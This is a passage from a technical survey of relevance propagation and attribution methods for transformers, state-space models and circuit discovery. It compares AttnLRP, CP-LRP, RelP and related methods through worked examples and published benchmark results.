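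Multiplying a relevance by a gradient can turn a negative relevance positive. If two attention weights of 0.5 have derivatives of 4 and −4, and their relevances are the products, 2 and −2, then multiplying by the derivatives again gives 8 and 8. The second weight lowered the score but now appears to have raised it. Achtibat and colleagues therefore describe the quantity as close to a squared relevance.

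In a second paper the same year, Chefer, Gur and Wolf dropped LRP and used $(\nabla A_b \odot A_b)^+$. In the example this gives 2 and 0, so the negative evidence disappears instead of changing sign. They found the simpler formula more faithful in layers where one sequence attends to another. Both versions leave out the feed-forward networks and the values, and neither can show evidence against a class. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps the first version's matrix multiplication but masks heads it classifies as unimportant.

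### Fixed attention weights

Ali, Schnake and colleagues returned to layer-by-layer propagation in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). Their method, which later papers call CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), treats two quantities as constants during the backward pass. The first is the attention weights. The output is then a linear function of the values, and the ordinary rule applies:

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{A_{ji}} = 0.$$

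Here $i$ and $j$ are tokens, and $p$ is a position in the list of numbers. In the product of 0.5 and 4, the value receives both units. The second constant is the standard deviation in layer normalisation, and treating it as constant gives the division into −0.5 and 1.5.

The product rule matches the signal-takes-all rule for gates in recurrent networks, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. It also has the same limitation, because it gives no relevance to queries and keys. A word that only directs attention towards another word therefore gets no credit.

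### Relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP, the method that Achtibat and colleagues proposed, sends relevance to both factors of a product. The uniform rule gives each of $N$ factors the share

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\,R.$$

This is also the Shapley value of each factor with a baseline of zero, because the product stays at zero until the last factor arrives. For the product of 0.5 and 4, each factor gets 1. Applied to the terms of the matrix product $AV$, the rule becomes

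$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}},$$

with a small stabiliser in each denominator. The product of queries and keys is split in the same way.

Between these two products, relevance has to pass through the softmax. Let $z_i$ be the logits and $s_i$ the weights. The derivative of $s_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $s_j(1 - s_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-s_j s_i$ otherwise. Multiplying by $z_i$, dividing by $s_j$ and passing on $R_j$ in that proportion gives

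$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

The hidden bias absorbs any relevance that this formula does not assign to the inputs, and does not propagate it further. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP also holds the standard deviation fixed. Achtibat and colleagues derive this choice from a Taylor expansion at zero without a bias term. They point out that an expansion at the actual input would assign nearly all the relevance to the bias. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the inputs would keep about a millionth of it.

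A single attention output shows how the methods differ. Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and −4 and logits of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is $3 - 1 = 2$.

| Method | First value | Second value | First logit | Second logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 1.65 | 0 | 3.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.82 |

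CP-LRP's relevance scores add up exactly to the output. In AttnLRP, the hidden bias absorbs 0.18, but unlike CP-LRP, the method assigns the first token relevance for attracting more attention.

Both methods are easy to program as a changed gradient. For the uniform rule, Arras and colleagues write the product as

$$\hat z = 0.5\,(z_a z_b) + \big[0.5\,(z_a z_b)\big]_{\text{constant}}.$$

The value is unchanged, but the software ignores the second term when it differentiates. Each derivative is therefore half as large, and multiplying it by its factor gives half the relevance. The softmax rule needs no change because it is already gradient times input. This shortcut was 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as Achtibat and colleagues' software on BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters. *Transformer Is Inherently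 a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same shortcut on forecasting models and averages the absolute relevances over many samples to score how much each variable matters.

### Scores on images and text

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing inputs in ranked order, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measuring the area between the two curves. A random ranking scores about 0. They used ViT-B-16, an image transformer, and LLaMA 2-7b, a language model, which they tested on IMDB film reviews and on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles.

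| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention times gradient (the second Chefer method) | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP used LRP-γ in the linear layers of the image model and LRP-ε in the language model, whose heatmaps showed no visible noise. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many altered images, scored 4.71 on ViT-B-16 but needed too much computation for the larger language models.

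A second test used SQuAD v2, where the answer to each question is a marked passage of the text, and measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the answer. On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP scored 0.94 and CP-LRP 0.91. On Mixtral 8x7b the gap was much larger, at 0.96 against 0.50. Mixtral uses another softmax to choose which few of its feed-forward networks process each token, and it multiplies computed values inside those networks. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap to these extra operations, so not all of it should count as evidence for sending relevance through attention.

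AttnLRP did not score best on every measure. On Mixtral, the overlap between the whole heatmap and the answer was 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.83 for AtMan, a method that suppresses the attention to one token at a time. A model can also use words outside the answer to find it, so a perfect overlap need not mean a perfect explanation.

### Conservation and the gains

Ali and colleagues motivated their rules by conservation. The improvement from gradient times input to CP-LRP is large, from 0.18 to 7.85 on Wikipedia. But a removal test depends only on how the tokens rank by relevance, so any gain must come from how relevance is distributed among them, not from conserving its total.

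Holding the normalisation fixed changes how relevance is distributed among the inputs. In the example with (1, 3), gradient times input gives both inputs zero, while the new rule distinguishes an input that raised the output from one that lowered it. This may explain much of the gain on language models, although the published scores don't separate it from the effect of fixing the attention weights.

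For the image model, most of the improvement came from LRP-γ. Replacing LRP-ε with LRP-γ in CP-LRP raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and switching from there to AttnLRP added only 0.13. LRP-γ suppresses noise in the linear layers, as it does in convolutional networks, but does not repair conservation in attention or normalisation.

The language results also suggest that conservation explains little of AttnLRP's lead. AttnLRP loses relevance at the softmax, as Arras and colleagues also note, but it beats CP-LRP, which conserves relevance there. Attention times gradient does not conserve the score at all and still beats CP-LRP on Wikipedia. The early rules that required conservation at the softmax produced the exploding heatmaps. Conservation is still a useful check for programming errors and for relevance that vanishes or doubles.

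### Finding the subject of a verb

Achtibat and colleagues tested their own method, mostly by removing tokens. Arras and colleagues, who work at the same Berlin institute, tested with subject-verb agreement instead. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", so a good heatmap should highlight that word. They built a data set of about 29,000 natural sentences and explained the difference between the logits for the correct and incorrect verb forms. A parser identified the subjects, which introduces some errors.

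They also included ALTI-Logit, a method that holds attention weights fixed but traces relevance between tokens only through attention. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
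| BERT large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 both methods with fixed attention weights did better. The plain gradient was near chance on Llama but matched AttnLRP on the smaller BERT model. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ across model families with similar components.

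Gradient times input did worse than both LRP variants on all six models, and slightly worse than chance on GPT-2 small, which confirms that the changes to the gradient matter. The results don't settle whether relevance should pass through the softmax, because the answer changes with the model.

The results also depend on the measure. When Arras and colleagues tested whether tokens in the subject had positive relevance and all other tokens had zero or negative relevance, every LRP variant did worse than randomly assigned signs. The measure assumes that no word outside the subject supports the correct verb form, which is probably false in real sentences.

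### The leave-one-out dispute

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) challenges AttnLRP on two grounds. It compares AttnLRP with leave-one-out, the effect of removing one token or pixel at a time, which depends only on the function the network computes.

Their first objection concerns implementation invariance. Take $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first:

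| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The uniform rule splits the relevance equally between the two factors at every product, so the factor that enters last gets the most. The two networks compute the same function and have the same gradients, but their explanations differ. The argument is correct, and it shows that the explanations depend on how the program groups the factors. Applying AttnLRP's own formula to all three factors at once would give each a relevance of 8.

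You and colleagues then tested networks with linear attention, which has no softmax and can be computed as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. Both versions used the same weights and classified small MNIST images with 85% accuracy. The correlation between their AttnLRP heatmaps was 0.79. Both sets of heatmaps were practically unrelated to leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing pixels, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients is implementation-invariant, so it gave identical heatmaps for the two versions, but this did not make them agree with leave-one-out, with which their correlation was −0.37.

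Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents regrouping them in this way. You and colleagues suggest that it may violate implementation invariance too, but the experiment doesn't test that.

They give two reasons for the second objection, which concerns the softmax itself. One is that equal logits still produce nonzero weights, so LRP might spread relevance over inputs that contributed nothing. AttnLRP's formula partly avoids this because it always assigns zero relevance to a logit of zero.

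The other, stronger reason is that the softmax rule uses the slope at the current logits, which is a poor guide to what happens when a logit changes a lot. Suppose two tokens have logits of 10 and 10 and values of 4 and 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 2. The uniform rule gives 1 to the first weight and 0 to the second. The softmax rule then gives the logits relevances of $10 \times (1 - 0.5) = 5$ and $10 \times (0 - 0.5) = -5$. Setting the first logit to zero lowers the output by about 2, and setting the second to zero raises it by about 2. The relevances therefore have the right signs but are two and a half times too large.

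To measure the effect, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT. They used single sentences from film reviews (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB). The last column gives the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant tokens first.

| Method and data | Correlation with leave-one-out | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|
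| AttnLRP, SST | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| CP-LRP, SST | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Leave-one-out, SST | 1 | 0.78 |
| AttnLRP, IMDB | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP, IMDB | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out, IMDB | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, while on IMDB there is hardly any difference. You et al. also fixed the attention weights in individual layers of AttnLRP. This improved agreement most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12 on SST.

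This is reasonable evidence that AttnLRP does something unhelpful in those layers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also gives the values all the relevance instead of half.

Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. On IMDB, its ranking did less than half as well as either version of LRP in the removal test. Leave-one-out can give low scores to two redundant words, such as "wonderful" and "superb" in a long review, even though the prediction depends on them together, as in DeepLIFT's saturation example. A method that agreed perfectly with leave-one-out would have the same defect. You and colleagues acknowledge that masking tokens may take the input outside the training data, and that they tested only BERT and a small linear network.

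On BERT, AttnLRP found the subject of a verb more often than CP-LRP, but CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on short reviews. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report results for DynamicLRP, a 2025 method that assigns a rule to each operation. When they skipped the softmax, it scored 1.46 in a removal test on the image model ViT-B-16, the same as AttnLRP.

Propagating relevance through the softmax is therefore an option to test on each model, but the evidence doesn't justify making it the default for all transformers. It is still necessary for identifying which tokens directed attention, because CP-LRP assigns zero relevance to queries and keys by construction. For the same reason, it matters when researchers trace relevance through attention heads to find circuits.

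### Relevance for positions

Attention on its own ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP rules lose the relevance of this information. In some models, the first layer receives the sum of a token's embedding $E_i$, which represents its content, and a position vector $P_i$. Their rule for the position is LRP-ε applied to that sum:

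$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(P_i + E_i).$$

If an entry of the embedding is 3, the entry for the position is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the position gets a relevance of 0.5. In DeiT, a family of image transformers, positions accounted for 9% to 22% of all relevance, depending on model size.

Llama and many other language models use rotary encoding, which multiplies every query and key by a rotation matrix that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues apply the uniform rule again, giving the rotation matrix half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They do this in every layer, then add up the positive relevances of a token's content and positions and discard the negative ones.

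Their formal example of why this is needed is less convincing than the arithmetic. It is an attention layer whose weights depend only on position and whose values are all the same constant. Existing rules give both tokens zero relevance, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful. But the output doesn't depend on the content of either token, so zero is the correct relevance for the content. The example shows only that a heatmap of content leaves out position.

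One test measures how well a relevance ranking identifies the tokens behind a prediction. On IMDB reviews with LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 0.779, relevance from positions alone scored 0.771, and the combination scored 0.796. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, the scores were 0.365, 0.374 and 0.377, in the same order. On DeiT, the combination did better in all six comparisons that removed the least relevant patches first, but in only three of the six that removed the most relevant patches first.

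Bakish and colleagues attribute these gains to restored conservation, but their final heatmap discards all negative relevance, so it no longer sums to the model's output score. An ablation on the IMDB test suggests that the way they add up the layers matters more. Without separate positive sums for each layer, the test score fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. This version still included positional relevance, so accounting for positions was not enough to produce the improvement.

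Positions alone do almost as well as AttnLRP. The relevance of a rotation matrix comes from the query and key that it rotates, so it also contains information about the token's content. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model can judge a review from word order alone.

### State-space models and computation graphs

Mamba, a state-space model, processes text without attention. It carries a memory from token to token, which in simplified form is

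$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t.$$

The factors $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current token, so these are again products of computed values. Suppose the memory is empty, $x_t = 4$ and $b_t = x_t/8 = 0.5$. The new memory is $b_t x_t = x_t^2/8 = 2$. Its derivative at $x_t = 4$ is 1, so gradient times input assigns 4 units to the token. Holding $b_t$ fixed in the backward pass reduces this to 2.

In 2024, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues published MambaLRP, which extends LRP to such models. According to Arras and colleagues, it modifies the nonlinear steps so that their values stay the same but multiplying the ordinary gradient by the activations gives the relevances. The approach is the same as for attention, although the formulas for individual steps must suit the architecture.

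Writing new rules for every architecture takes a lot of work. Achtibat and colleagues' software needs a modified copy of each model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias developed DynamicLRP to avoid this model-specific work. Deep learning software already records every operation, such as addition or multiplication, in a computation graph, which it uses to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward, using a propagation rule for each type of operation. Lee and Millan Arias implemented rules for 47 types.

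The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1, so the software doesn't keep $a$ or $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then divides the relevance and passes the shares down the path it has already followed. If skip connections make two branches wait for each other, the program lets a promise search ahead.

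Lee and Millan Arias illustrate addition with the shares

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c.$$

This is the one-sign rule that Bach and colleagues rejected because it hides evidence against a class. Every skip connection in a transformer is an addition, so under this rule a block that works against the prediction could appear to support it. The same rule got a perfect score on removal tests in the small network, so those tests may not reveal the problem.

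On the convolutional network VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 in a removal test, against 1.69 for Zennit's version of LRP. On SQuAD v2, the token it rated most relevant was within the correct answer in 93.70% of cases for RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, and in 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. Across 15 architectures, it had a rule for 31,440 of 31,465 operations, including 3,397 of the 3,421 in a small Mamba model. Lee and Millan Arias did not test whether its heatmaps for Mamba are faithful.

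## Relevance of neurons, attention heads and circuits, from 2019

LRP computes a relevance for every hidden neuron as it works backward to the input. If the backward pass stops at a hidden layer, the result shows which internal parts of the model contributed to the score. In the small network, LRP-0 gives $h_1$ a relevance of 3 and $h_2$ a relevance of −1.

We can check such values with an intervention, which changes a unit inside the network and reruns the remaining layers. Setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $h_2$ to zero raises it by 1. These changes match the relevances exactly because the output is a linear function of the hidden neurons. This match is not guaranteed in deep networks, so a relevance ranking of their units still needs testing.

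### Ranking attention heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used LRP to find which attention heads matter in a translation model. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had six layers of eight heads. They propagated relevance back from the logit of the most probable next word to an encoder layer, then summed the relevances of each head's neurons. They normalised these sums within each layer, so the scores can be compared only between heads in the same layer.

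In every layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the others, and many of these had a recognisable role. Positional heads put their largest attention weight on the previous or next word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words such as a verb and its subject. One head in the first layer pointed to rare words. Its attention was spread out, so a ranking by how strongly each head concentrates on one word would have placed it low.

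Voita and colleagues tested how many heads the model needs by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate and continuing training with a penalty on open gates. On one English–Russian data set, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points. On another, a model with 17 encoder heads left still had heads for every role.

These interventions show that most heads are dispensable, but they are only indirect evidence for the LRP ranking. Training determined which gates closed, and the encoder could adapt as heads disappeared. For example, some positional heads took over syntactic roles. Removing heads in order of relevance, without retraining, would have tested the ranking directly. Such a test would have been useful because the LRP rule used here for products divides relevance in proportion to the factors, and that rule did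 hardly better than random deletion in the tests on recurrent networks.

### Passing relevance through chosen neurons

A head's relevance is a single number. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, also wanted to know where in the image a hidden unit finds its evidence. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) lets relevance continue only through chosen neurons:

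$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,m_k R_k,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 for a chosen neuron and 0 for any other in that layer. In the small network, choosing $h_1$ gives the inputs 6 and −3, and choosing $h_2$ gives them 1 and −2. The two heatmaps add up to the ordinary one, 7 and −5.

Achtibat and colleagues find out what a unit responds to by collecting the images in which it has the highest relevance. Researchers usually collect the images that activate the unit most, but a unit can be strongly active without affecting the prediction.

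They used CRP to examine a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. In one layer of VGG-16, the filters with the most relevance at the watermark detected white strokes in written characters. Setting the 20 most relevant filters to zero one after another showed that they helped the model recognise the safe but were not decisive.

One of these filters was also highly relevant for pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, many of which had similar watermarks. It was relevant for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web too, so deleting it could harm valid predictions. These further findings are based on relevance scores and inspection of the pictures, without an intervention for each class.

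Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study to test whether such explanations help people. They trained two classifiers, one of which used a black border as a shortcut, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Recognised the influence | Correctly ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

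Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident, at about 77%. Participants rated CRP the least clear. They knew in advance which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP helps people discover an unknown one.

### Activation patching

Research on language models often looks for a circuit, a small set of components that produces a particular behaviour. The standard intervention for finding one is activation patching. It runs the model on an original input $x_o$ and on a second input $x_p$, the patch input. It then repeats the original run with the activation of one component $n$ replaced by its value from the patch run. If $L$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits, the effect of the component is

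$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(x_o \mid n \leftarrow n(x_p)\big) - L(x_o)\big],$$

averaged over pairs of inputs.

Some studies replace an activation with zero or with its average over a data set. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that both can push the model into states that no real input would produce. Replacing the activation with its value on another input reduces this risk.

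The drawback is cost. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes, the number of runs grows with the number of inputs times the number of components. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate:

$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x_p) - n(x_o)\big)^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\Big|_{x_o}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. The estimate has the same weakness as gradient times input, which is the special case where the patch value is zero. In the small network, gradient times input gave the effect of removing $x_1$ as 7 instead of 4. This error can make the method unusable. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied how language models close brackets and went back to real patching because a version of attribution patching did not find reasonably faithful circuits.

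### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the structure of attribution patching but replace the derivative. LRP relevance can be written as an activation times a coefficient, $R_n = n\,\rho_n$, and relevance patching (RelP) uses that coefficient:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x_p) - n(x_o)\big)^\top \rho_n.$$

The cost stays the same, because a modified backward pass computes all the coefficients.

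With LRP-0 in a ReLU network, $\rho_n$ is the ordinary derivative, so RelP would also predict a fall of 7 in the small network. The two methods' predictions differ only where the propagation rule differs from the gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for the linear layers and changed the treatment of layer normalisation, activation functions and, in some models, multiplicative gates. They used no special rule for attention.

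In the earlier layer-normalisation example, with inputs (1, 3), both derivatives of the second output are zero, but RelP's coefficients are −0.5 and 0.5 because it holds the standard deviation fixed.

| Patch | True change in the second output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) replaced by (3, 1) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 3) replaced by (2, 6) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

RelP is exact for the first patch, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged, but wrong for the second, which doubles it. Its advantage therefore depends on how much patching changes the standard deviation in practice.

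Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured this on indirect object identification. A typical prompt says that Anna and Tom went to the shop and that Anna gave a book to, and the model should continue with "Tom". The patch input swaps the roles of the two names. They patched three kinds of component: the outputs of attention, the outputs of the feed-forward networks (MLPs), and the residual stream, which is the running sum of everything the blocks have added so far. These are some of the correlations with real activation patching over 100 prompt pairs, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

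| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. This is strong evidence because the estimates were compared with the results of intervening on the same components. However, the comparisons cover only one task with very similar sentences, and RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that were all twice the true effects would still score 1.

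### Circuits of individual neurons

Components can also be much smaller than a whole attention or MLP output, such as single neurons. Many researchers had assumed that neurons are a poor choice because a behaviour seems to involve too many of them. They instead use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time.

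A circuit $C$ is faithful if the model still works when every unit outside it is fixed at its average activation:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with all units fixed. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

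Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a different conclusion about neurons, arguing that earlier comparisons used the wrong ones. An MLP computes a long list of activations and then mixes them into a shorter output. Earlier work had treated the entries of that output as neurons. Using the activations instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

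Arora and colleagues measured that gain with integrated gradients, so it did not come from relevance. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features. Ranking the neurons by RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness. Holding those neurons fixed, instead of the others, removed nearly all of the behaviour. Relevance therefore produced the smaller of the two improvements, and it also cut the number of backward passes tenfold.

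RelP also gives weights for the connections between neurons. If neuron $s$ feeds neuron $t$ with the coefficient $\rho_{st}$, the flow between them is

$$\frac{v_s\,\rho_{st}}{v_t}\,R_t,$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their activations. For directly connected ReLU neurons without biases, this is simply the LRP-0 message from $t$ to $s$. In the small network, the flow from $x_1$ to $h_1$ is $\tfrac{1\times 2}{1}\times 3 = 6$. With about 100,000 connections chosen this way, the circuit kept over 80% of the model's behaviour.

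In a case study, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From the 257 neurons that RelP selected, they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a chosen factor, which changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

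The experiment confirms that these neurons affect the answer. What each group does is less certain, because people selected the neurons partly for having descriptions that fit.

RelP has less of an advantage for larger components. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, its average error was 0.08, the same as for attribution patching with the ordinary gradient, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on the benchmark. Each method was better on two of the five tasks, and they tied on the fifth.

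### Neurons for one language

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons in LLaMA2-7B that the model needs for one particular language. They computed each neuron's relevance with AttnLRP on many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They then selected neurons by the kurtosis of these relevances,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A neuron qualified for a language if its kurtosis was high for that language and low for the others.

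Kurtosis is a strange measure for finding necessary neurons, because it favours neurons that rarely matter. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half of the Vietnamese texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, while one with a relevance of 1 on only one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98.

Fortunately, Le and Li also tested their selection by setting the neurons to zero. These are the scores on multiple-choice tests in each language:

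| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| Selected for English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 |
| Random, same number as for Vietnamese | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 |
| Selected for Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 |

The Vietnamese neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they are not specific to Vietnamese, since removing them also lowered the English score by about 0.11. The Chinese selection failed, because removing it lowered the Chinese score less than removing random neurons did, and lowered the Vietnamese score more than the Chinese one. Le and Li nevertheless describe their method as consistently better than random selection. The difference between the Vietnamese and Chinese results would not have been visible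 from relevance scores alone.

The Vietnamese neurons had a more selective effect on the chat version of the model, although Le and Li had chosen them using the base version. The Vietnamese score fell from 0.407 to 0.287, while the English score fell only from 0.472 to 0.443.

### Layer-wise target propagation

RelP, as defined for patching, needs a second input for comparison. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, propose an alternative method (LTP) that doesn't. LTP starts from the vector the model uses to compute the target word's logit and carries it backward through the network. A component's score is the product of its output and the vector that reaches it.

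Where attention or a gate multiplies quantities, LTP splits the signal between them using adjustable weights. In attention, LTP by default sends half of the signal through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. AttnLRP's uniform rule gives the same split, and LTP also takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP.

Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with real activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the task with the two names, the two methods had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.39. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

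They also kept only the highest-ranked heads and neurons and measured how much of the correct word's probability remained. On factual questions, LTP's combined score for this test and its reverse, which removes the top-ranked units, was 123.5, against 81.4 for attribution patching. Part of that lead is questionable, because scores above 100 mean that the reduced model was more confident than the full one, which is not the same as reproducing its behaviour. On the task with the two names, LTP scored 86.9, below the 92.9 from simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. The comparison did not include RelP, so it can't show whether LTP or RelP finds components better.

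As the weights were varied, LTP ranked input words best when 50% to 70% of the signal went through the values and the corresponding path in the MLPs. It ranked heads and neurons best when only about 20% went that way and the rest went through queries, keys and gates. A rule that holds attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, may therefore suit heatmaps of the input better than a search for components.
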